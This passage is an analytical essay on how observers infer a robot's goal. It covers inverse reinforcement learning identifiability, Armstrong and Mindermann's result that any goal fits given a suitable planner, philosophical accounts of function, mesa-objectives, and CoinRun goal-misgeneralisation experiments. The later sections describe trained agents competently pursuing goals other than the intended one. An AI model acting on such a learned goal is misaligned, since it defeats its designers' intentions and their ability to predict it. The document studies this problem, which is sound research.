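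With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for every step the cylinder spends on the floor, the floor is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the tray is worth 0, a hard push has an average value of 9 and a gentle push an average value of 1, so the robot's policy is optimal for the floor goal. By the same calculation, hard pushing is optimal whenever the floor's reward is *at least as high* as the tray's. It is therefore also optimal for the clear-table goal, which rewards the floor and the tray equally. It is even optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy then earns zero.

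Ng and Russell knew that many reward functions would fit the observed behaviour, so they added a rule for choosing one. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they looked for a reward function that also had desirable properties, such as separating the observed policy clearly from others. One version picks the reward function under which the agent's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. If the penalty is small, this rule would give the floor a high score and the tray a low one. It would therefore select the floor goal over the clear-table goal, although nothing the robot has done supports one over the other.

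### How people infer goals

People also infer goals from movements, usually without being aware of any calculation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that observers have a rough model of how an agent with a given goal would plan its actions, and that they use this model to work backwards from the actions they see to the goal.

The model allows for some errors. An agent usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, and it rarely makes expensive mistakes. Its chance of taking action *a* is

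P(*a* | goal) = exp(β × EV(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × EV(*a*′)),

where EV is the expected value of an action given the goal, the sum covers all available actions, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better ones. An observer then uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of the observed actions under each goal by how likely that goal seemed beforehand.

To test this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked places, A, B and C. They told the participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of these places. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. In some mazes, a wall had a gap. When the alien walked around the wall even though the gap was a short cut to B, participants rated B less likely than when there was no gap.

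The best version of the model let the alien change its goal occasionally, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings. A version with one fixed goal reached only 0.82. A much simpler rule, which uses only the alien's latest step, reached 0.96. It failed mainly where the latest steps suited A and B equally. By then the alien had walked around the wall, and participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they were remembering the earlier part of the path. When Baker and colleagues showed another 16 people longer paths and asked about an earlier point, the correlations were 0.95 for the best version, 0.57 for the fixed goal and 0.91 for the simple rule.

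This is good evidence that people reason roughly as the model does when they already know that something has a goal and what the possible goals are. The experiment doesn't test whether people can discover either one themselves. In the model, the alien could also see the whole maze, so its beliefs about the maze were always true. The robot's designers can't assume that the robot's beliefs are true, because one of their explanations depends on a false belief.

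### Two pushes and three hypotheses

The same formula can be applied to the cylinders. Let β be 5, and give the outcome the robot wants a value of 1 and the other outcome a value of 0. Under the floor goal, a hard push has an expected value of 0.9 and a gentle one 0.1, so the robot pushes hard with probability

exp(4.5) / (exp(4.5) + exp(0.5)) = 0.98.

Under the tray goal, the answer depends on what the robot expects each push to do. It may confuse the effects of the two pushes and believe that a hard push leaves the cylinder in the tray nine times out of ten.

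| Hypothesis | Value the robot expects from a hard push | Value it expects from a gentle push | Probability of a hard push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor goal, true beliefs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Tray goal, true beliefs | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Tray goal, outcomes confused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 |

Suppose an observer starts by thinking all three explanations equally likely. After one hard push, the probability of the tray goal with true beliefs falls to about 1%, and the other two rise to just under 50% each. Those two would still be equally likely after a thousand hard pushes. If the observer had started out thinking the confused robot four times as likely as the one with the floor goal, the pushes would not change that ratio either.

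Allowing for errors does let us reject the reward of zero. A robot with that reward would choose each push half the time, so the chance of its pushing hard ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. A robot with the clear-table goal would also choose each push half the time, because both pushes always clear the table in this example. In the real workshop, a gentle push might leave the cylinder standing, which would give that robot a reason to push hard.

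### What an observer can learn from new layouts

Amin and Singh asked how far an observer could get by choosing the surroundings in which to watch an agent.

Amin and Singh first set aside differences between rewards that no observer could detect. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, never changes which policy is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. They also include the reward that is zero in every state, because it fits any behaviour in any number of surroundings.

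The remaining problem is *experimental* unidentifiability, where two different reward functions predict the same behaviour in the surroundings tried so far. In the paper's example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square *y* that lies on the way. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent settles for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, the observer also learns roughly how much it prefers *x*.

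An observer who could arrange the consequences of every action would need few experiments. The designers would first let the robot choose between pairs of places for the cylinder to find which it prefers most and least. Suppose these are the floor, which scores 1, and the tray, which scores 0. To find the side table's score, they offer a choice between leaving the cylinder there for certain and a gamble that sends it to the floor with probability *q* and to the tray otherwise. If the robot leaves the cylinder on the side table when *q* is 0.5 but takes the gamble when *q* is 0.75, the side table's score is between those figures. Each further choice halves the range, so after seven choices the designers know the score to within 0.01. They can run many such comparisons in one layout, and the number of layouts grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error they will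 accept.

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic to control an agent's surroundings so completely. In their simulations the observer could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average. They report that an observer can find the right reward function effectively by choosing further mazes that rule out as many reward functions as possible.

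These results are for agents that never make a mistake. Cao and colleagues treat agents that choose better actions more often, as in the formula for the pushes, but plan several steps ahead. They also allow the reward to depend on the action as well as the state. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability of action *a* in state *s*, and let λ measure how random the agent is, so that a β of 5 corresponds to a λ of 0.2. They prove that the policy is optimal for such an agent exactly when the reward has the form

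*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (average of *v* over the next states),

where *v* can be *any* assignment of values to states. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The observer learns only 30 independent numbers from the policy, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 10 numbers are free.

Because of this freedom, an observer can explain the same push by a reward for the push itself or for its result. If each trial consists of one push and we ignore discounting, all three of these reward functions make the robot push hard 98% of the time, because each gives a hard push an advantage of 0.8.

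| Reward function | Reward for pushing hard | Floor | Tray | Advantage of a hard push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cylinders on the floor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Likes pushing hard | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Likes cylinders in the tray, but likes pushing hard more | 1.6 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.8 |

According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect give every state the same value, and so treat the agent as short-sighted. An observer who used such a method here would conclude that the robot likes pushing hard.

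A second layout can distinguish the three possible goals. Suppose the designers put the lip behind the tray again, so that either push leaves the cylinder in the tray nine times out of ten. A robot that only likes cylinders on the floor no longer has a reason to prefer one push, so it pushes hard half the time. A robot that only likes pushing hard still pushes hard 98% of the time. A robot that likes both the tray and hard pushes now pushes gently about once in 3,000 trials. Each layout gives the designers one equation in two unknowns, the reward for a hard push and the difference in reward between floor and tray, so they need both layouts to find the two values.

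Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. An observer who knows an agent's policy in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can recover the reward function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to several agents that share a reward function but act in different environments or discount the future differently. The added constant is still unknown, no matter how many agents the observer watches.

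All this depends on getting the discount factors right. Suppose two robots are rewarded only for getting cylinders on the floor, and the reward of 1 arrives one step after the push. The robot with a discount factor of 0.9 pushes hard 97% of the time, and the robot with a discount factor of 0.5 does so 88% of the time. An observer who wrongly takes the second factor to be 0.8 can still fit both robots' behaviour perfectly, but will conclude that the floor is worth 4 and that each hard push carries a penalty of 2.16. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) proves more generally that, with the wrong discount factors, the reward functions that fit the behaviour may not include the true one. It recommends inferring the factors along with the reward, which is easier when the agents or their surroundings differ a lot.

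### Any goal fits, given a suitable planner

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong beliefs is mistaken about how the robot turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the observer assumes nothing about that process. They had in mind an AI system inferring what a human wants, but their proof applies equally to inferring a robot's goal.

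A *planner* is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It covers everything that affects how an agent acts on its goals, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are *compatible* with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows π, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation, and has to work out *p* and *R*.

The theorem has two parts. The first is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it is given proves this. The second is that for every planner that can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.

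Armstrong and Mindermann then describe three pairs that fit any policy whatever. They call these pairs *degenerate*.

The *indifferent* pair combines the planner from the proof with a reward of zero everywhere. On this description the robot has no goal. This resembles the fixed response, except that the behaviour can have any degree of flexibility.

The planner in the *greedy* pair takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to the action the robot actually takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. Under this pair, the robot wants to make exactly the movements it makes, and it never makes a mistake.

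The *anti-rational* pair reverses both parts. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the robot does, so the robot always chooses the action it least prefers.

Reversing both the planner and the goal also leaves the behaviour unchanged in more sensible descriptions. If a planner that usually picks the better push, combined with the goal of getting cylinders onto the floor, produces the robot's behaviour, then so does a planner that usually picks the *worse* push, combined with the goal of keeping them off the floor. Such a robot would take a cylinder round a raised lip and over the edge, each time getting the result it wanted to avoid. No test of its behaviour could rule this out, because the robot would act the same way in every test under either description.

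This matters to anyone who wants to help an agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, the policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake when judged by some reward function the helper can't rule out. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption.

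The robot's designers mostly want to predict it, not please it, and an observer who knew its whole policy could already do that. The difficulty for them arises when something changes either the planner or the reward function but not both. In an informal version of the argument, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch. It then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may always want to press the first button, and the switch forces it to stop. It may always want to press the second, and the switch lets it. Or the switch may change what it wants. Someone who has read the agent's complete program can predict every press but still has all three descriptions to choose from. The designers face a similar choice if the robot starts filling the tray after further training.

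### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs, although the pairs look contrived. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for the simplest pair that fits the robot's policy is 5,000 bits long. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns this into a program for the policy, and another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If the two instructions take 30 bits in total, no degenerate pair needs more than 5,030 bits. The same argument works for a program of any length, so even a very complicated agent has degenerate descriptions nearly as short as its shortest description. Reversing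 a sensible pair adds even less to the length, because it takes only two minus signs.

A difference of 30 bits could still matter. If each extra bit halves a description's initial weight, as in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, a description that is 30 bits shorter than another starts with odds of about a billion to one in its favour. The sensible description of the robot could therefore start far ahead, provided it is the shortest.

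Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible description of a human being is probably not among the simplest. It has to specify how irrational the person is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include how much stronger, and why. It would also have to specify what counts as rational where people disagree, as they do between cultures, within one culture and even with themselves on different days. None of this information can be derived from the policy, so including it makes the description longer. If the sensible description is 100 bits longer than the shortest one, the degenerate pairs are at least 70 bits shorter than the sensible description.

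They present this last step as a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a simple robot than for a person. Simplicity gives hardly any reason to prefer "it wants cylinders on the floor and knows how they roll" to the reversed description, and not much reason to prefer it to "it wants them in the tray and has the two pushes the wrong way round", even though there is little to dispute in the first description.

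The result also depends on how one measures simplicity. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version, finds the proof suggestive but notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the usual ways machine learning researchers penalise complicated models. One reader proposed counting computing time as well, because a perfectly rational planner whose reward function has to reproduce every human bias would probably run slowly.

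### Assumptions that people share

Even if behaviour fits every goal, people still understand one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably, and that people didn't learn these from observation alone.

Armstrong illustrates this with a poker game in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Alice has to decide whether to match Bob's bet. If she does, she may want his money and expect to win, or want Bob himself and expect to please him by losing. Readers objected that her other behaviour would soon give her away. She might flirt with Bob, confess to a friend or catch sight of his cards. Armstrong agrees, but says these things count as evidence only because we assume Alice is like other people. There could be an agent that wants Bob yet behaves in every situation exactly as a person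 who wants money would, though it wouldn't be human as we understand humans. He therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", since we only need to find out which assumptions people already make about each other.

This reply helps more with people than with robots, because we expect people to learn from what they see, and a network may have stopped learning. Participants in Baker and colleagues' experiment could interpret an alien only because the instructions supplied the assumptions they needed, that the alien was intelligent and was going to A, B or C.

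Other readers thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to infer any agent's goal. One gave the example of picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich. The anti-rational description implies that he would rather have stabbed himself, and the indifferent one implies that he didn't mind which he did, so he saw good reason to reject both. Armstrong replied that any particular wrong reward function is easy to reject, but that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The reader answered that each such example excludes a large class of wrong reward functions at once. They didn't settle how many examples it would take.

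Another reader suggested requiring the planner to be competent, meaning that the agent does much better by its own reward function than it would by acting at random. This excludes the anti-rational robot, but it also excludes the confused one. A robot pushing at random would get half of the cylinders into the tray, while the robot that wants them there but has the pushes the wrong way round succeeds only about 11% of the time. If the designers' robot were confused in this way, the requirement would lead them to conclude that it wanted the cylinders on the floor. Someone replied with a similar point about people. If we are unknowingly making a terrible future more likely, an AI system that assumed we were competent would infer that we wanted that future.

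### Looking inside the agent

The theorem concerns an observer who has only the policy, but two agents with the same policy can work differently inside. Armstrong describes two programs that might play Alice's hand. The first estimates her chance of winning from the strength of her cards and matches the bet if the chance is above one half. The second estimates her chance from how confident Bob looks and matches the bet if it is below one half. Alice has an excellent hand and Bob looks very confident, so both programs match the bet. It's natural to describe the first program as trying to win and the second as trying to lose.

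That conclusion depends on what the numbers inside the programs stand for. A number that goes up when Bob looks confident might be an estimate of how good his cards are, or of how well he bluffs. Armstrong suggests checking how the number changes with experience. If the program is shown Bob's cards after each hand and corrects the number towards their actual strength, that is evidence that the number estimates how good his hand is. The designers could apply the same test to the robot. If they found a number in its network that predicts whether a push will leave the cylinder in the tray, and the arm always makes the push with the highest number, they would have a reason to prefer the mistaken tray goal to the floor goal.

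*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists three sources of normative assumptions about people. An observer can examine the internal models people use to judge a situation, look for signs of regret or surprise, or trust certain statements, such as those people make when relaxed and in private. Only the first requires looking beyond behaviour, though deciding which behaviour counts as regret also takes some judgement. Surprise might help even with a robot arm. If the robot predicts the result of each push and registers an error when the prediction fails, a fall should produce a large error under the mistaken tray goal and a small one under the floor goal.

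A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that this only moves the problem, because the theorem also applies to working out which method people use to infer each other's preferences. Armstrong conceded that this was no easier than working out the preferences themselves, but he didn't think it insoluble. He proposed looking in the brain for the partial models people make of a situation and the labels "better" and "worse" that they attach to parts of it.

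The critic thought this more promising than other approaches but pointed out that somebody still has to decide which labels belong to the person. Someone who imagines what a friend would like has a model of the friend in her head, and the labels in that model aren't her own preferences. Similarly, a robot trained to work alongside people might represent its designers as wanting cylinders in the tray. An engineer who found a tray labelled "good" in its network would still have to find out whether that label affects the arm.

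## What the designers' aim and the training history show

Unlike a visitor to the workshop, the designers know what they wanted the robot to do and have the records of its training. If a system's goal depends on where the system came from, they may be able to identify the robot's goal without watching another push. The eighty falls were failures if the robot's goal is the one its designers intended, but successes if it is the one the camera rewarded.

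Philosophers who think origins matter usually begin with biology. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so on the mainstream theory, pumping blood is the heart's function. A diseased heart still has this function, even though it fails to perform it. But a heart is not an agent, as Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Anyone who wants to infer the robot's goal from its training therefore has to explain why training gives it a goal and not just a function.

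### The bird that learns to eat red pellets

Fred Dretske's explanation was that learning puts behaviour under the control of thought. According to Butlin, Dretske counted an output as an action if it meets three conditions:

- An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of the surroundings.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

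Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the reward strengthens the link between that state and pecking. The link forms because the state is a reliable sign of pellets; if it had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would rarely have been rewarded. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because it "thinks" they are there.

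A trained robot with the fixed response could meet these conditions too. During training, some pattern in its network becomes active when a cylinder is in view, and the learning algorithm links that pattern to a push because pushing cylinders raises the score. When the finished robot pushes at a painted ring, Dretske could say that it has mistaken the ring for a cylinder. If an engineer had written the same rule by hand, the robot would make the same pushes, but none of them would be actions. The conditions concern only what sets off a push, so a robot could meet all three without adjusting its pushes to bring about any outcome.

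By Butlin's account, Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter when evolution or a designer could set up the same link. One reply is that without a learning requirement, too many things would count as agents. A thermostat has a state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating, and scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some state that goes with the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it does seem to state the desired result without giving a reason for it. He suggests adding that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. A robot that has learned for itself how cylinders roll has this independence, while a hand-coded robot has only the information its engineer put in. Butlin grants Dretske the learning requirement for the sake of argument,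 but admits that it needs further justification.

Dennett's objection seems right if the aim is to predict the robot. An engineer could write a planning program with the goal of getting cylinders onto the floor and give it an accurate model of how they roll. The robot would then push them round a raised lip and past a tray without having learned anything. An observer who refused to attribute a goal to the robot because it hadn't learned its behaviour would give up the easiest way to predict what it does.

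### Learning from rewards and learning from answers

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, assigns pictures to 1,000 categories. In training it gives each category a probability, receives the correct label, and adjusts its weights to make that label more likely next time. This is *supervised learning*, in which the feedback specifies the correct answer. A pattern of activity that correlates with pandas comes to produce the output "panda", partly because of that correlation, so Dretske would have to call AlexNet an agent. Butlin thinks it merely performs a function, as a heart does.

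He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Nobody tells DQN which move was correct. It receives only the change in the score and the next picture on the screen, which depends partly on its own move. A move that earns nothing may be necessary to reach a position where high scores are possible. DQN therefore estimates the total reward that will follow each action *a* in each situation *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). After each action, it shifts the estimate in the direction of

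*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount factor, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose the robot learns in this way, with a discount factor of 0.9, and changes each estimate by half of this amount. It has to slide a cylinder past an obstacle, which scores nothing, and then push it off the table, which scores 1. Both estimates start at 0. On the first trial, the estimate for the push rises to 0.5 and the estimate for the slide stays at 0. On the second trial, the slide leads to a situation the robot already rates at 0.5, so the estimate for the slide rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The robot is now more likely to slide the cylinder because doing so lets it make the push that scores.

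Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental*. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it learned to select its outputs through a process that takes account of how they affect later inputs and serves to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. In his sense, all agents have goals and nothing else does. DQN qualifies as an agent, but AlexNet doesn't, because its outputs don't affect which picture comes next.

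Whether the robot has a goal, on Butlin's account, depends on how long each training trial lasted. If a trial lasted for several pushes, the robot could learn to use one push to set up the next, and Butlin would say that it has one. If the designers reset the table after every push, nothing the robot did affected what it saw next. Its training would then resemble a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which a system only has to learn which option gives the most reward. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are generally not agents, and that a hand-coded robot is not one either, even if its program takes it efficiently through a maze.

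A system that copies an agent's behaviour perfectly may not be an agent itself. The designers could record what the trained robot does in every layout, then use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin accepts that the first robot would have a goal and the copy would not, because the copy's training took no account of what the pushes lead to. But he thinks the first robot would keep its goal after the designers froze its network, since the same history would still explain its pushes. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin goes further for systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead. He thinks they may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

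The original and its copy would behave alike in every room, so knowing which of them has a goal in this sense wouldn't help predict what either will do, and Butlin doesn't claim that it would. His account gives a standard for judging an agent's actions, which is whether they tend to bring more reward. He says the account isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind, or the difference between an animal that pursues a goal and one that acts from habit. If the robot learned over several pushes per trial, it met the standard with all eighty falls, whichever of the five explanations is correct.

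### The machine that accepts the wrong coins

Ruth Millikan gives history a larger role in prediction. She uses the term *proper function* for, roughly, what something was selected or designed to do. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), she argues that even an observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance relies on an assumption about design. Suppose the visible corner of a sheet of paper has ink marks that match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if we thought the marks came from a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if something made the creature sensible in general.

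Whenever the designers infer from ten detours that the robot will take an eleventh, they assume that training gave it a general ability rather than just happening to produce ten lucky pushes. Millikan's argument is convincing up to this point, but it requires only that the robot has *some* history that would explain such an ability. The robot could be very good at reaching an outcome that nobody selected it to reach.

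Millikan also remarks that a clothes dryer's circuit diagram shows how the dryer is meant to work, which is why the diagram is useful when the dryer breaks down. The designers' plans for the arm likewise show what the arm was meant to do, which may not be what it does.

A machine's function can change while the machine stays the same. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes an American drinks machine with a device that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. A metal slug may put it in the same state, which is an error. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters. If the local drinks company chose the machine because it can detect these coins, accepting an American quarter is now the error. If the machine arrived by accident, its function changes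 only once people begin to use it for balboas, not when it accepts the first one.

The robot's function could change in the same way. Suppose a recycling firm buys the robot because it drops cylinders, and puts a bin below the edge of the table. Dropping cylinders, which was an error in the designers' workshop, would then be the robot's function. But the robot would still push a cylinder across felt to the same place as before. The designers therefore can't use whether a fall is an error in this sense to predict what the robot will do next.

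Dennett's opponents, who include Dretske and Jerry Fodor, can accept all this about a coin machine, because its purposes come from people. But they think human minds have meanings of their own. Dennett replies that people's purposes come from natural selection and are just as open to interpretation. Millikan agrees that these purposes come from selection, but thinks what selection favoured is mostly definite. An observer may have poor evidence about a creature's history, but that doesn't make the history indefinite. The robot's designers have unusually good evidence about its history, since they can look up every push and its score.

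### "In the tray" or "off the table"

Even complete training records may not settle what the training selected *for*. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, report Fodor's example of a frog that catches flies. Suppose all the flies around it are small, dark flying things, and nothing else is. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small, dark flying things will then eat equally well, so natural selection gives no reason to say that the frog's target is one rather than the other. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the target could also be "a fly *or* some other small, dark thing".

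The robot's training records may not show whether training selected for putting objects in the tray or for getting them off the table. If every object that left the table during training landed in the tray, each push that did one also did the other, so the records would contain the same pushes and scores in either case.

The designers can tell what was selected for more easily than a biologist could, because they know how the selection worked. Training rewarded bare table top in the camera's view and took no account of the tray, so it selected for "off the table" rather than "in the tray". But a wood-coloured cloth over a cylinder would also have raised the score, so perhaps the training selected for "out of the camera's sight". Millikan accepts that what selection favours is often vague in this way, but she thinks the vagueness stays within narrow limits. That seems right here, since "in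 the tray" is still ruled out.

Deciding whose selection counts is harder. Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources for an AI system's purpose, without choosing between them: the designers' intentions, whatever promotes the system's own equivalent of survival, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. For a hand-coded robot, the designers' intentions are the obvious choice, so every fall is a failure. For the trained robot, the designers' intentions would make the purpose moving cylinders to the tray, but survival would make it clearing the table, because the algorithm altered whatever scored badly.

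### Being optimised for something and pursuing it

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, commonly deny that a system's origins determine what it pursues. Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, distinguishes being *optimised* for something from *optimising* for it. People can optimise a bottle cap heavily for its purpose, but it has no goals. Evolution optimised humans for replication, and they have goals, but replication is rarely one of them. Mikulik remarks that far more people would donate sperm and eggs if they cared about replication directly. Alex Turner made a similar claim in the title of a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

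Mikulik's essay introduces a longer report, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Mikulik and others. The report uses *base objective* for the objective by which a training process selects a system, and *mesa-objective* for the objective the resulting system pursues if it is goal-directed. For the robot, the base objective is the training reward and the mesa-objective is the learned goal. Like the bottle cap, a robot with the fixed response has no learned goal.

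In Mikulik's example, an agent learns to reach the exit in mazes where the exit door is always red. Its designers then freeze its policy and move it to mazes with blue doors and red objects. There it might walk into walls, go reliably to the door, or go reliably to a red object. In the last two cases it would be natural to name different goals, although the reward in training was the same. Experimenters have since trained real agents whose goals differed from the reward in this way.

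Mikulik also argues that the reward can't be the policy's goal, because the policy makes each decision without access to the reward, and nothing can pursue what it can't access directly. This seems too strong. A woman can work for the good of great-grandchildren she will never meet, because she can think about them. A robot could likewise have an internal model of the camera and choose pushes that it expects to score well. Mikulik allows that a policy might contain an accurate representation of the reward, and this weaker claim is enough to distinguish the reward from the policy's goal. The robot might aim at a high score, but we would need evidence that it does.

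Cappelen and Dever reach a similar conclusion with the example of a program that approves or rejects loans and learns from the effect on the bank's overall finances. Saying that the program looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances doesn't identify what it looks for in an application. If a human adviser gave that answer, we would think he was hiding something. He must be looking for some feature of the applications, and improving the bank's finances is his reason for looking for it. Similarly, the camera's score explains why the robot came to push as it does, but doesn't show which feature of the scene it is trying to change.

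They add that two networks trained on the same data, with some randomness in the process, can classify new cases differently. If that also happens with goals, two robots with identical training records could have different goals for where the cylinders should go. Butlin could agree, because the records would still provide one standard for judging both robots. But the designers could not use the records to predict which robot will push a cylinder past the tray.

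### Goals that have no name

The robot's goal may also be something the designers have no word for. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that the states of AI systems might have contents that human languages can't express, and that the facts that determine those contents might differ from the facts that determine what humans mean. In one of their examples, a program searches a large amount of data for the cause of falling lifespans and picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and an area of high pressure. It may have found a real cause that fits none of our categories. They also suggest that the meaning of "snow is white" in the output of the language model GPT-3 might depend partly on how a web archive extracted and stored the model's training text.

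Cappelen and Dever describe much of this as exploratory, and they acknowledge that it could lead to absurd claims. Someone might claim that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because the position of a rock's quartz crystals determines what it says. They answer that a proposal about where content comes from must also explain how the facts it cites could give rise to content at all. If the content is truth-conditional, for example, differences in the crystals would have to explain differences in what makes a statement true, and they don't.

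The robot's network might respond to some mixture of brightness, outline and position that usually changes when a cylinder falls. "On the floor" would then be only an approximate description of its goal. The designers could still use that description wherever it predicted the pushes correctly, but if it failed in some room, they would learn that the goal was something else. They should therefore not assume that the right explanation is among the five they began with.

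### What the records are good for

The training records are still evidence about the robot's goal. If they show that the robot had already seen many cylinders roll onto the floor, it is less likely to be aiming for the tray and pushing cylinders off by mistake. If the training used only cubes and all of them stayed in the tray, the robot was never rewarded for sending an object to the floor, so it would be surprising if that were its goal.

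The records also show which conditions stayed the same during training. If the tray was always in the same place, the robot can't have learned from its score to distinguish the tray from that place, so the designers know they need to move the tray.

The designers can go further by repeating the training. Suppose they train twenty new networks in the same way and run the four tests on each. Twelve have the mistaken tray goal, two have the floor goal, and six have neither. If the designers consider only the tray and floor goals, they should start with odds of 6 to 1 that the original robot has the mistaken tray goal.

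A push in the felt-covered room could change those odds. Suppose a robot with the floor goal sends the cylinder over the open edge there 90% of the time, while a robot with the mistaken tray goal does so 5% of the time. If the original robot sends the cylinder over the edge, that result is 18 times as likely under the floor goal, so the odds shift from 6 to 1 for the mistaken tray goal to 3 to 1 for the floor goal.

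## Experiments with trained agents that pursue the wrong thing

Since 2021, researchers have trained agents in environments where two goals earn the same reward, then changed the environments to see which goal the agents pursue. Most of these agents play simple video games, so researchers can train many copies, move a single object and record where each copy goes.

### The coin at the end of the level

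In the first of these experiments, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. The 100,000 training levels had different obstacles and enemies, but the coin, which was the only source of reward, always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

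The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, so they hadn't stopped working. Langosco and colleagues call it a *capability* failure when an agent dies or gets stuck, and goal misgeneralisation when it competently goes to the wrong place. The two failures need different fixes, as do the robot's false beliefs and unintended goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), giving a planning agent a more accurate model of its surroundings would probably reduce capability failures but could make goal misgeneralisation worse.

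An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have been slightly drawn to the coin, or it may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a test that favours the second explanation. Ten agents trained on the same game earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

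This doesn't rule out a failure of perception. An agent that wanted coins but couldn't recognise one in the middle of a level would do equally well with an invisible coin. Langosco and colleagues found some evidence against this when they compared the rewards predicted by the agent's critic for 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference, even at the end of the level, where it had always been in training. But the critic doesn't choose the agent's actions. To find out whether the part that does had detected a coin in an unusual place, they would also have had to examine that part's internal activity.

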